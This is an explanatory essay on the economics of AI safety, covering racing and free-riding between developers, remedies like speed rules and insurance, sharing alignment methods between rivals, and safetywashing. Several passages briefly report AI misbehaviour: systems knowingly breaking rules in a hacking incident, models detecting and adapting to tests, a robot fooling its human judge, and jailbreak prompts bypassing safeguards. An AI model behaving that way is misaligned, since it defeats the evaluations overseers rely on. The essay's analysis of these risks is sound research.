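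The regular meetings could also lead to an agreement on speed. In Gan's model, each company chooses one research share for the whole period and can't react to the others. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can react to each other, endless racing is stable when the shared danger is low but not when it is high. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development, and at the White House he described the accord as only "a start". Trump's AI adviser David Sacks seemed to think the job was done, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

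### Remedies for free-riding and for racing

If free-riding is the main problem, governments should either make developers take into account the harm they could cause to others or fund the safety work that developers neglect. Ordinary liability isn't enough for a global catastrophe, because a ruined company can't compensate anyone. A government would have to charge for the risk in advance, for instance through compulsory insurance or a tax on dangerous training runs.

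If racing is the main problem, the remedy has to reduce the reward for arriving first or limit everyone's speed. Making it easier for customers to switch to a later, better model would reduce the reward. So would a pledge to donate windfall profits, a remedy that Bova and colleagues examined. The following results from Gan's main scenario show how much some of these remedies might help.

| Remedy | Chance of catastrophe |
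|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| One company slows almost to a stop | 57% |
| Every company spends 25% of its computing power on safety | 54% |
| Two companies race instead of three | 53% |
| A head start helps half as much in winning the prize | 49% |
| A common rule delays everyone by up to 12 months | 47% |
| A common rule has no limit on delay | 6% |

A common rule on speed addresses both causes, since it makes each company's restraint conditional on everyone else's and doesn't change their relative positions. This may be why some AI companies ask for regulation while they spend billions on going faster. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that such requests need not be purely public-spirited, because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. But a company's support for a common rule doesn't show whether it is racing or free-riding, because a free rider may also be willing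 to contribute if everyone else has to. Better evidence would be whether companies become more careful as their lead grows, as the racing explanation predicts.

Limits on computing power are less reliable. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical number. With few competitors, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety, so restricting chips could make it less safe. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

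A common rule would also have to satisfy competition law. Gan distinguishes limits on research speed from agreements on prices or output, which would harm customers more directly, but doesn't claim that exempting speed limits would be harmless. The rule would also need inspection, because a company that secretly sped up while its rivals kept to the limit would gain as much of an advantage as it would in an open race.

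## Can one safety breakthrough protect everyone?

Free-riding and racing would both matter less if one laboratory found a reliable way to align highly capable AI. Other developers wouldn't have to repeat the research, and even one in a hurry could copy the method faster than it could invent its own. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect that if one state found and shared a solution, others would probably adopt it. No state wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligent system, so even enemies have a reason to share the solution. Similarly, during the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

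### Who pays and who waits

If alignment follows the best-shot rule, we would expect the actor with the most to gain relative to its costs to pay for the research while everyone else waits. That would probably be a rich country with a lot to lose, or a leading developer that already has the researchers and the models to test ideas on. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that most AI safety research comes from American researchers working without foreign co-authors. This fits the prediction, but the paper's chart covers only papers with an American author, so it can't show how much research other countries do on their own.

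When two actors are both willing to pay, they may duplicate each other's work, or both may wait. Suppose a method costs $30 billion to find and is worth $100 billion to each of two states. A state that does the research nets $70 billion. A state that waits gets $100 billion if the other does the research and nothing if it doesn't. Waiting and acting are equally good when the chance that the other state acts is

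1 − 30/100 = 70 per cent

If the states can't communicate and each acts with that probability, both do the research 49 per cent of the time and neither does it 9 per cent of the time. They could avoid both outcomes by talking, though each would still want the other to pay.

### Several attempts at once

Duplication is useful if the first attempt might fail. When n attempts each have an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose an attempt costs $10 billion and succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and that a solution is worth $50 billion to each of four states.

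| Number of attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds | Value of the last attempt to one state | Value of the last attempt to all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $15 billion | $60 billion |
| 2 | 51% | $10.5 billion | $42 billion |
| 3 | 66% | $7.4 billion | $29 billion |
| 6 | 88% | $2.5 billion | $10.1 billion |
| 7 | 92% | $1.8 billion | $7.1 billion |

A state acting alone would pay for a second attempt but not a third, so the four states would fund only two attempts in total, even though funding six would be best for them as a group.

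The attempts also have to differ from one another. Suppose every team pursues the same idea, which has a 50 per cent chance of being a dead end, and each team has a 60 per cent chance of making it work if it isn't. One team then has a 30 per cent chance of success. With five such teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 49 per cent, slightly less than with two teams pursuing unrelated ideas. Someone with money for one more team should therefore look for a new idea first.

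Unlike extra draws from Scher's urn, extra attempts at alignment need not add to the danger, because researchers can test many ideas on existing models. They lose this advantage if they can test an idea only by building a more capable system.

### From discovery to protection

A safety method protects nobody until developers use it. Each developer has to learn about the method, make it work on its own systems, accept its drawbacks, and keep applying it when outsiders can't see. Suppose each of five developers has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step. If the chances are independent, any one developer has a 66 per cent chance of completing all four steps, but the chance that all five developers do so is only 12 per cent.

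So once somebody has made the discovery, the weakest-link rule replaces the best-shot rule, as in the fight against a disease, at least if any of the five could cause a global catastrophe.

The first step can fail because a safety announcement may also reveal to rivals how far a laboratory has progressed. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software, and launched a project to help defenders fix them. Competitors also learned from the disclosure that such a model was possible.

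*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Haotian Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found evidence of a danger and must decide whether to publish it. A public warning lets defenders reduce the risk but may prompt a rival to speed up. Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose if a rival speeds up, so they publish less often. In one example, among laboratories that find a danger, 18 per cent of the advanced ones publish a warning, compared with 28 per cent of the others. The rival speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings.

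Paying laboratories to publish leads to more warnings, but it also makes the rival more likely to respond to each one. In the example, if the reward is large enough, the rival always speeds up and the warnings increase the risk of an accident. A confidential channel to defenders works better. When laboratories can use one, the rival speeds up after only 8 per cent of public warnings, and the overall reduction in risk is more than six times as large.

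These figures rest on assumed costs and benefits, and the model covers warnings rather than solutions. Publishing an alignment method could also reveal a laboratory's progress, but a confidential channel would be less useful in that case, because the method has to reach a rival to make the rival's AI safer, whereas defenders can fix software without a rival's help.

Even if a method is public, it may not work on other systems. A tool that detects deception by reading one model's internal activity has to be adjusted for the next model, whereas a rule about when to halt a test can apply to any model. Nuclear history also suggests that simple methods are easier to share. Bucknall and colleagues explain that early permissive action links were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive weapons information. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding found that sharing more complex safety technology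 took close technical cooperation and great trust. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) applies this finding to AI. An alignment method that depends on the details of how a company trains its models would be more like the complex technology than the early links.

How hard a safety method is to adopt depends largely on how much time it takes. A developer can easily accept a method that adds two weeks to a year of work, especially if it also makes the model more useful. A method that adds three months could use up a top company's entire lead over the best open-weight model.

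Proof of adoption matters because a developer that suspects its rivals of skipping a costly method has reason to skip it too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much such proof could be worth. In its model, two countries pause capability research for 36 months, and the one that is behind learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If it instead matched the leader's safety knowledge and inspectors could confirm its research effort, the chance of a global catastrophe would fall from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. The pause could hold for about 25 months instead of 19, because cooperation would be worth more to both countries. The gain disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

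### What developers share now

Companies already share some of their safety work. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models and later published the results. In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on a hacking incident involving AI agents and Hugging Face, and the evaluation group METR published a separate investigation. Rendall and colleagues cite both reports as evidence that AI systems sometimes knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them.

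Most of this sharing is about problems rather than solutions. A company that learns a rival's model deceived its testers can look for the same fault in its own model, but it won't learn from this how to remove it.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from American companies and Chinese universities. It lists several "areas of mutual interest", where developers would benefit from sharing their work even with competitors. These areas include some methods of verification, standards for managing risk, risk evaluations, and thresholds for when a risk is too high. The list draws on the work of Bucknall and colleagues, so the two sources aren't independent evidence.

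The 2026 edition, with contributors from 13 countries, limits the common interest to research outside sensitive intellectual property. The contributors concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. For AI-generated images of child abuse, they considered the science fairly mature and said progress depended mainly on common standards, adoption, and safeguards that people can't easily remove. In these cases, another breakthrough would do less good than getting more developers to use existing methods.

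### What rival states can share

Bucknall and colleagues looked for areas in which rivals such as the United States and China could cooperate on safety research without much danger. They considered four risks:

- The research could make AI more capable everywhere.
- It could help a rival catch up.
- It could expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid.
- It could give a rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

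They then applied these risks to four areas of research.

| Area | Main risks of cooperation | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to check claims about a model or data centre | Inspectors may learn about chips and security; a hidden backdoor could let a state fake compliance | Easier |
| Protocols: agreed procedures and best practices | States may push for standards that favour their own companies | Easier |
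| Infrastructure: shared software and computing power | A rival could use it to build more capable or harmful systems, or tamper with it | Harder |
| Evaluations: tests of what models can do | Test methods can improve a rival's models; some tests require secret knowledge | Harder |

Verification is relatively safe because it can be limited to claims that both sides already know about. For instance, a method for confirming how much computing power a training run used probably wouldn't help anyone build a better model. Protocols mostly contain what both sides already know.

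Evaluations are riskier because testers try to bring out a model's best performance. Telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built that instruction into some of their products. A state that shares a new technique like this may improve its rival's AI as well as its rival's tests. But Bucknall and colleagues don't rule out cooperation on evaluations. Rivals could jointly test for false or biased answers, for example, without revealing anything about weapons.

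The assessment covers the risks of cooperation and leaves the benefits for later research, so the safest area to share may not be the most useful. None of the four areas is alignment research itself. Verification and protocols would help most later, when developers adopt a method and have to prove they have done so. Rivals may therefore find it easier to check that everyone uses a breakthrough than to work together to find one.

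### Trading knowledge for restraint

Companies and states have reasons to keep safety knowledge to themselves. The training details that make a method work may be among a company's most valuable trade secrets. A state may see military value in a technique that makes AI follow orders more reliably. Rendall and colleagues add that racing encourages secrecy and would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Rivals can also react quickly to news of a company's progress. Haotian Ding says that OpenAI began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

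Sharing can still slow a race if the other side gives something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which a leading state shares some of its technology and a laggard agrees not to pursue the most powerful kind of AI. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

In the model, every discovery brings some benefit, and one will eventually give the state that makes it a decisive advantage. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older, already tested one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader is sure to reach the decisive discovery first, the laggard gets technology without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents.

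When the stakes are high and ordinary discoveries are fairly valuable, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In an example from Stafford and Trager, it works when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard would rather race because it has a good chance of winning. With a lead of three or more, the leader has so little to fear from a race that it would rather stop sharing.

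Sharing technology with the laggard can persuade it to stop racing when paying it would fail. If the leader only paid, it would keep moving further ahead until it no longer needed to pay, and the laggard, expecting this, would refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. The sharing deal can survive even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, as long as that research would gain the laggard little.

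Whether sharing prevents a race therefore depends on its terms. Sharing can prevent a race if the leader keeps a suitable lead and the laggard agrees to restraint in return, but a gift that reduced the lead from two discoveries to one could restart the race. Stafford and Trager don't model spending on safety, though they note that the leader would be under less pressure to cut corners if the laggard dropped out.

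Their bargain also works only if the leader can stop sharing. Publishing an alignment method protects more people, but the leader can then no longer trade the method for restraint, because a state that breaks the agreement would still have it. To protect more people and still have something to trade, the leader could publish its safety methods and trade other technology.

Stafford and Trager use the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical example. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Some of the research they cite found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, though countries that signed the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme.

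### Does safety work have to be redone?

Sceptics doubt that one breakthrough could be enough, because each generation of models may need new safety methods. Evidence from the most widely used alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly supports both sides. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, and developers around the world have since used it on several generations of models. But Bucknall and colleagues note that users can still bypass the resulting safeguards with cleverly written prompts, and that current safety methods may not work well on AI that acts more independently.

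Some tests have become outdated faster. A safety test is most informative when the model behaves as it would in normal use. Rendall and colleagues report that frontier systems can now often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes adapt their behaviour. A test that gave reliable results for an older model may therefore make a newer one look safer than it is.

The danger depends heavily on how long safety knowledge stays useful. Gan's model multiplies the hazard by e^(−S), where S is the stock of safety knowledge, and a year of research at the normal rate adds about 1.03 to S. The model assumes that this knowledge never goes out of date. The table compares that assumption with two others, in which half or all of the existing knowledge becomes useless at the start of each year. It gives the remaining hazard as a share of the hazard without any safety research.

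| Length of research | No knowledge goes out of date | Half does each year | All of it does each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| Three years | 4.5% | 16% | 36% |
| Many years | Close to 0% | 13% | 36% |

If half the knowledge goes out of date each year, research can never bring the hazard below about 13 per cent of its original level, and the hazard would rise again if the research stopped. Someone would therefore have to keep paying for a laboratory that kept making discoveries.

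The best-shot rule can still apply if each generation of AI needs new safety methods. Scientists update the flu vaccine regularly, and each update can protect people in many countries. Similarly, one laboratory could find a method for each generation of AI and publish it for everyone. The rule doesn't apply if every developer has to redo the research for its own models, because one laboratory's discovery would then make only its own systems safer.

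Frequent updates also leave less time for the slowest developer to catch up. Suppose a new generation of models arrives every six months with a method for making it safe. If the slowest developer takes four months to adopt each method, all developers are fully protected for only two of every six months.

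## How much of AI safety pays for itself?

A laboratory that has to keep updating its safety methods needs steady funding. Customers can supply some of it, because much safety work also makes AI more useful. For example, a chatbot that follows instructions reliably is less likely to cause an accident and easier to sell. Such work is an impure public good because it benefits the laboratory as well as the public.

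### Private returns and voluntary supply

The economists Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler analysed such goods in the 1980s with a joint-product model. In this model, each unit of effort yields a private benefit for whoever makes it and a public benefit for everyone, and nobody can get the private benefit without producing the public one.

Take the earlier summation example, with three companies in place of the three states. A unit of safety work again costs 8, and each company gains 12 − 2X from another unit when the total is X. But the company that does the work now also earns v per unit in extra sales. It keeps going until

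v + 12 − 2X = 8

so the companies supply 2 + v/2 units in total. The best level for the three together is (28 + v)/6, because all of them share the public benefit of each unit.

| Share of the cost that sales cover | Level supplied | Best level | Supplied, as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4.67 | 43% |
| 25% | 3 | 5 | 60% |
| 50% | 4 | 5.33 | 75% |
| 75% | 5 | 5.67 | 88% |
| All | 6 | 6 | 100% |

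Public money can displace private effort in this model. If sales cover half the cost, the companies supply 4 units, but if a government pays for one, they supply only 3. A government adds more by funding work that no company would do. Suppose a unit costs 14 and brings in no sales. The first unit would be worth 11 to each company, so none would pay for it alone, although it would be worth 33 to the three together.

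### What customers pay for

Companies have reasons to make safe products, because customers pay less for a product they know to be unsafe, courts can award damages, and regulators can impose fines. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described these incentives in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. They thought the incentives most plausibly explained why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety.

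They expected all three pressures to be weaker for AI. Buyers can't inspect a complex model, and regulators may not understand it much better. The harm also often falls on someone other than the buyer. For example, a biased program for assessing defendants before trial harms the defendants, not the court that bought it. People who sue can't recover more than the company has, however large the disaster.

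The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes much the same problem seven years later. Companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. When someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without her consent, the harm falls on her rather than on the developer.

Developers also have more commercial reason to fix common failures than rare ones. A customer who uses a model 10,000 times will see an error that occurs in 1 per cent of uses about 100 times, and can switch to a better model. The same customer has only a 0.01 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100 million uses. The table roughly ranks safety work by how much of its benefit the developer can expect to capture.

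| Safety work | Private return | Who else benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and following instructions | High, because customers notice it daily | People affected by customers' mistakes |
| Security | Fairly high, because it protects trade secrets and customers' data | People whom thieves could harm with a stolen model |
| Refusing harmful requests | Mixed, because it protects the company's reputation but annoys some users | Possible victims of misuse |
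| Defences against rare catastrophes | Low, because success is invisible | Nearly everyone |

Models are trained separately to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible and then trained it to be harmless. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) quotes a tester who posed as an opponent of AI while using the early version. That early version suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them.

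When accidents cost the businesses that buy AI money, competition between those businesses can increase spending on safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a developer that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. Each agency spends more on safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot lowers its costs and helps it win business from the others.

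The developer may still spend too little, because its training benefits every agency and it recovers only part of their gain through fees. Suppose it keeps half the gain, and that quadrupling its safety data only doubles the data's value to the agencies. By Tsoy's formulas, it would collect about a quarter of the amount of data that would be best for the industry, as long as the agencies also do some training of their own. The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, for which the developer's private return would be even lower.

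### Which work needs public money

Guest and his co-authors advise governments and foundations to favour alignment work that reduces large-scale risks a lot relative to how much it increases AI's usefulness. Companies already have strong reasons to make AI useful, so outside funding for that may only replace their own spending. The recommended work includes research on keeping AI systems from seeking more power than they need, and building small, contained cases of dangerous misalignment for researchers to study.

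This advice is hard to apply, and Guest and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers disagreed about some of the examples. Work on honesty might expose a system that is deceiving its operators, or it might just make a chatbot better at answering everyday questions, which companies would pay for anyway. A public funder with a large budget would also run out of the best opportunities and have to fund work with more commercial value.

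Evidence from 2025 and 2026 broadly fits this division. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that companies have extensively refined reinforcement learning from human feedback, which improves their products. Trout suspects that they do too little exploratory research, such as work on AI with provable safety guarantees, because it costs a lot at the start and rivals can use the results. Trout also concludes that most of the competing companies planned to deal with catastrophic risks when they arose.

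The new market for AI insurance shows a similar split. Start-ups and established insurers such as Munich Re sell cover for AI failures, so some businesses will pay for protection. But Trout found that these products covered only small and medium accidents.

Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though evidence on their long-term effectiveness is limited. Adoption is a poor guide to how much developers spend on safety, because a measure can cost a great deal or almost nothing. Even a published safety budget would be hard to interpret, because the same training can make a model both safer and more useful.

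### How one accident could hurt every developer

An accident at one company can turn customers and regulators against its whole industry. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, American nuclear operators realised that they were "hostages of each other" and set up an institute that inspects plants and recommends improvements. Only members can buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer, which uses the inspections to set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but adds that it relies on a government regulator that can revoke licences.

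AI developers may be in a similar position. Suppose an accident would cost the developer responsible $50 billion and each of its four rivals $20 billion. A precaution that cuts the chance of this accident by two percentage points is worth $1 billion to that developer and $2.6 billion to the industry. The developer would pay up to $1 billion for it, so concern for its own reputation leads it to spend something on safety. But it would not pay $2 billion, even though the industry as a whole would gain. A shared reputation is a public good within the industry, and careless companies can free-ride on it.

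It can also give companies a reason to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did.

Trout suggests requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through an insurer they own jointly. This insurer would have reason to fund safety research because it would pay for an accident at any of its members. But it would have little reason to fund new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its members' current products. The Three Mile Island accident also happened even though a conventional insurer covered the operators' liability. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.

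### When safety research makes AI more capable

The private return on safety work often comes from a capability spillover, a gain in what AI can do that results from work meant to make it safe. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox" and warn that safety is hard to separate from capabilities. For instance, better tools for understanding a model's internal workings can help people both supervise it and build riskier applications.

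They list some work that developers can separate from capability research, including tools that detect harmful content, procedures for responding to incidents, and shutdown mechanisms. Work that is harder to separate includes technical alignment research and improvements in reliability. Evaluations appear on both lists, because a simple test for a safety property may reveal little about how to improve a model, while a test that requires sophisticated AI reasoning may reveal a lot.

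Spillovers can also happen through sales. Human feedback made GPT-4 more useful, so customers were willing to pay more for it, and OpenAI had more money to train its successors. Other spillovers are directly technical. One team working on letting models handle longer texts wrote that its work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from research on models' internal workings. Guest and colleagues doubt that such accidental discoveries matter much overall, since so many people are already trying to make AI more capable.

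The safety work that companies fund most readily is therefore often the work that speeds up AI the most. It can still be worth doing, but a government that counts all of it as a contribution to public safety will overestimate how much safety the market provides.

### When a safer system invites riskier use

Making a system safer can also lead a company to release it when it would otherwise have held it back. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley" problem. Suppose releasing a system would earn its developer $10 billion and benefit everyone else by $10 billion, but a catastrophe would cost the developer $50 billion and everyone else $950 billion.

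| Chance of catastrophe if released | Developer's expected gain | Everyone's expected gain, including the developer's | Does the developer release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −$2.5 billion | −$230 billion | No |
| 10% | $5 billion | −$80 billion | Yes |
| 1% | $9.5 billion | $10 billion | Yes |

The developer releases the system once the chance of catastrophe is below 20 per cent, but the release benefits the world only if that chance is below 2 per cent. Safety work that cuts the risk from 25 to 10 per cent therefore prompts a release that makes the world worse off, while work that cuts the risk to 1 per cent makes the world better off. Modest safety improvements can backfire similarly in Stafford and colleagues' race model.

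Guest and colleagues propose licences so that a regulator could block a release whose risk is acceptable to the developer but not to society. The regulator would need to estimate the risk well enough to distinguish, in this example, a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe from a 3 per cent chance, which is difficult for an event that has never happened.

### The safety tax and subsidies

A "safety tax" is the extra cost of deploying an aligned AI system instead of an equally capable one that is not aligned. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that divide their computing power between performance and safety:

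performance: p = B × (computing power for performance)^β

safety: s = A × (computing power for safety)^α × p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that a company avoids causing a disaster, so s = 4 means four to one, or an 80 per cent chance. A and B measure how productive the company is, and α and β measure how quickly its results improve with more computing power. The safety tax depends on θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is zero or negative, there is little or no tax. This may be true of self-driving cars, since people are unlikely to buy an unsafe one.

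Doubling both kinds of computing power multiplies a company's odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at four to one. Doubling then improves the odds to about 4.8 to one if the tax is light (θ = 0.5) but worsens them to about 3.4 to one if it is heavy (θ = 1.5). Cheaper computing power therefore makes identical competitors safer under a light tax and more dangerous under a heavy one.

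Subsidizing computing power for a somewhat more careful company often reduces overall safety, because its rival may take less care in order to keep up. A subsidy so large that nobody can compete with the recipient works better, because the recipient no longer has to race and can be very safe. This assumes that the company gains nothing from better performance once it is sure to win, which is doubtful for a real business. Jensen and colleagues checked their results by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them in general.

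A grant reserved for safety work seems more promising than cheap computing power, which a company can use for anything. In Tsoy's model, subsidies for safety work raise safety provided they go to the travel agencies when the agencies do some safety training of their own, and to the developer otherwise. But the grant must pay for work the company had not already planned, or the company can spend the money it saves on capabilities.

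### Real safety or the appearance of it?

Optimists expect alignment to pay for itself, because nobody wants to buy AI that ignores instructions. Sceptics think customers and the public reward companies for looking safe. Both views depend partly on whether companies' published tests measure safety.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared 26 chat models. They combined scores on 12 tests of ability into one capability score, using the weighted mix that captured the most variation between models, about 71 per cent. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and measured how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 per cent means the same order, and −100 per cent means the reverse.

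| What the safety test measures (name of test) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI (QuALITY) | 89% |
| Knowledge of everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33% |
| Resisting tricks that people wrote to bypass safeguards | −31% |
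| Not simply repeating the answer a user prefers | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −88% |

Ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so the top four safety tests in the table tracked capability at least as closely as ability tests did. About half of the safety tests that Ren and colleagues examined were closely tied to capability. A company can improve its scores on these just by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing". They criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one such test as a measure of bias, although its creators had included those questions only for comparison.

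How closely a property correlates with accuracy can depend more on the measure chosen than on the property itself. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70 per cent confidence, 70 per cent of them are right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards a model for being right more often, and its correlation with accuracy was 95.5 per cent. The correlation was only 20 per cent for a measure of calibration error alone.

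A high correlation also partly supports the optimists. If a test measures something worthwhile and scores rise as models become more capable, companies will provide that kind of safety while pursuing better products. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that larger models won't solve. The negative correlations show some of these problems, since more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear and knew more that could help someone build a weapon. These results come from models released by 2024, and some may not hold for models trained since.

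The optimists are probably right about failures that buyers often see and suffer from themselves. The sceptics have a stronger case when a failure is rare or harms someone else, because buyers then have to rely on tests and promises. In an early experiment, researchers trained a robot to pick up objects and had people judge its success on camera. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Such misjudgements are harder to avoid with newer models that can detect when someone is testing them.

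Fixing a visible problem can even make a deeper one harder to notice. Microsoft's Bing chatbot was blatantly misaligned when it was released in 2023, and Microsoft could apparently have prevented much of this with existing methods. Guest and colleagues think it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't, because those methods might not have worked on more capable systems, and the chatbot's failures made more people aware of misalignment without doing much harm.

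## Are there thresholds below which safety efforts fail?

Customers pay for some safety work, but a partial effort may protect nobody if safety is a threshold good, like the villagers' well. AI could have two such thresholds. A very capable system may cause disaster unless its safety reaches a certain level. A pause in AI development may protect the world only if enough developers join it.

A pause can fail because it is too short or because a capable developer doesn't join. If every developer stops for one year but researchers need three to learn how to control the next generation of systems, the pause only delays the disaster. If one year would be enough but a single capable developer keeps going, the others may have stopped for nothing.

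### When nobody knows where the danger begins

As in the three-state example, nobody is tempted to free-ride when everyone knows where the threshold is. Suppose ten countries would each lose $20 billion if the climate crossed a tipping point, and cutting emissions by one unit costs $1 billion. If they know that cutting 100 units in total will prevent the disaster, each can cut 10. A country that cut only 9 while the others cut 10 would save $1 billion but lose $20 billion.

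Now suppose the required total could be anything from 50 to 150 units, with every value equally likely. Within that range, each unit cut lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth $2 billion to the ten countries together but only $0.2 billion to the country that pays for it. The ten would do best as a group if they cut 150 units, but each country does best by cutting none, so they free-ride again.

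| Where the threshold lies | Value of the last unit to the country paying for it | Can the countries sustain full protection? |
|---|---|---|
| At exactly 100 units | $20 billion | Yes |
| Between 95 and 105 | $2 billion | Yes |
| Between 90 and 110 | $1 billion, the same as its cost | Only just |
| Between 50 and 150 | $0.2 billion | No |

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this idea in the laboratory by varying whether players knew where the threshold was and how much they would lose by crossing it. When players knew the location, success was almost assured, even if they were unsure how large the loss would be. In the example above, a loss of anywhere from $10 billion to $30 billion would still average $20 billion, so a country would still want to do its part. When players didn't know the location, cooperation collapsed.

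The theory also predicts a sharp line between success and failure, which in the example falls where the range of uncertainty is 20 units wide. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the amount of uncertainty and found that behaviour changed sharply around the predicted line.

Talking did not keep groups from failing when the threshold was uncertain. Players pledged less than they had proposed for the group, then contributed less than they had pledged. Groups did especially badly when they didn't know how likely each possible threshold was. They did better when some players signalled early that they would contribute and the group shared the burden fairly.

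AI is closer to this last, worst case than the climate is. Climate negotiators at least agreed on a warming limit of 2°C (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2013). AI has no equivalent figure, nor an agreed scale on which to put one. Experts don't even agree on whether the danger is large. Surveys cited in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) suggest that between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, so about half or more put the chance lower. The figures also don't show how capable an AI system would have to be to cause the disaster. There may be no sharp threshold, if the danger simply grows as systems improve.

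### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Even a known threshold may move. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, two firms each choose how fast to raise their capability, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race), while the safe level of capability rises at a speed g between 0 and 1. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a lower rate, β, with its rival's. While either firm is above the safe level, a shared disaster could strike at hazard rate λ.

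The firms can race, or they can "pace" by advancing only as fast as the safe level rises. The following results assume that λ is the same at any distance above the safe level.

| Hazard | What is stable |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| λ between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing |

The lower cutoff is the growth in profits that each firm gives up when both slow down. If the hazard is smaller than that, both firms are better off racing. The upper cutoff is the growth in profits that a firm gives up when it slows down alone, which is larger because its rival's progress continues to reduce its profits. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

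In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. If time is measured in years, these hazards mean that the chance of disaster within a year is 39 per cent at the first cutoff and 63 per cent at the second. The cutoffs are so high because profits in the example grow 2.7-fold a year when both firms race. If racing were less profitable, the firms would slow down at lower levels of danger.

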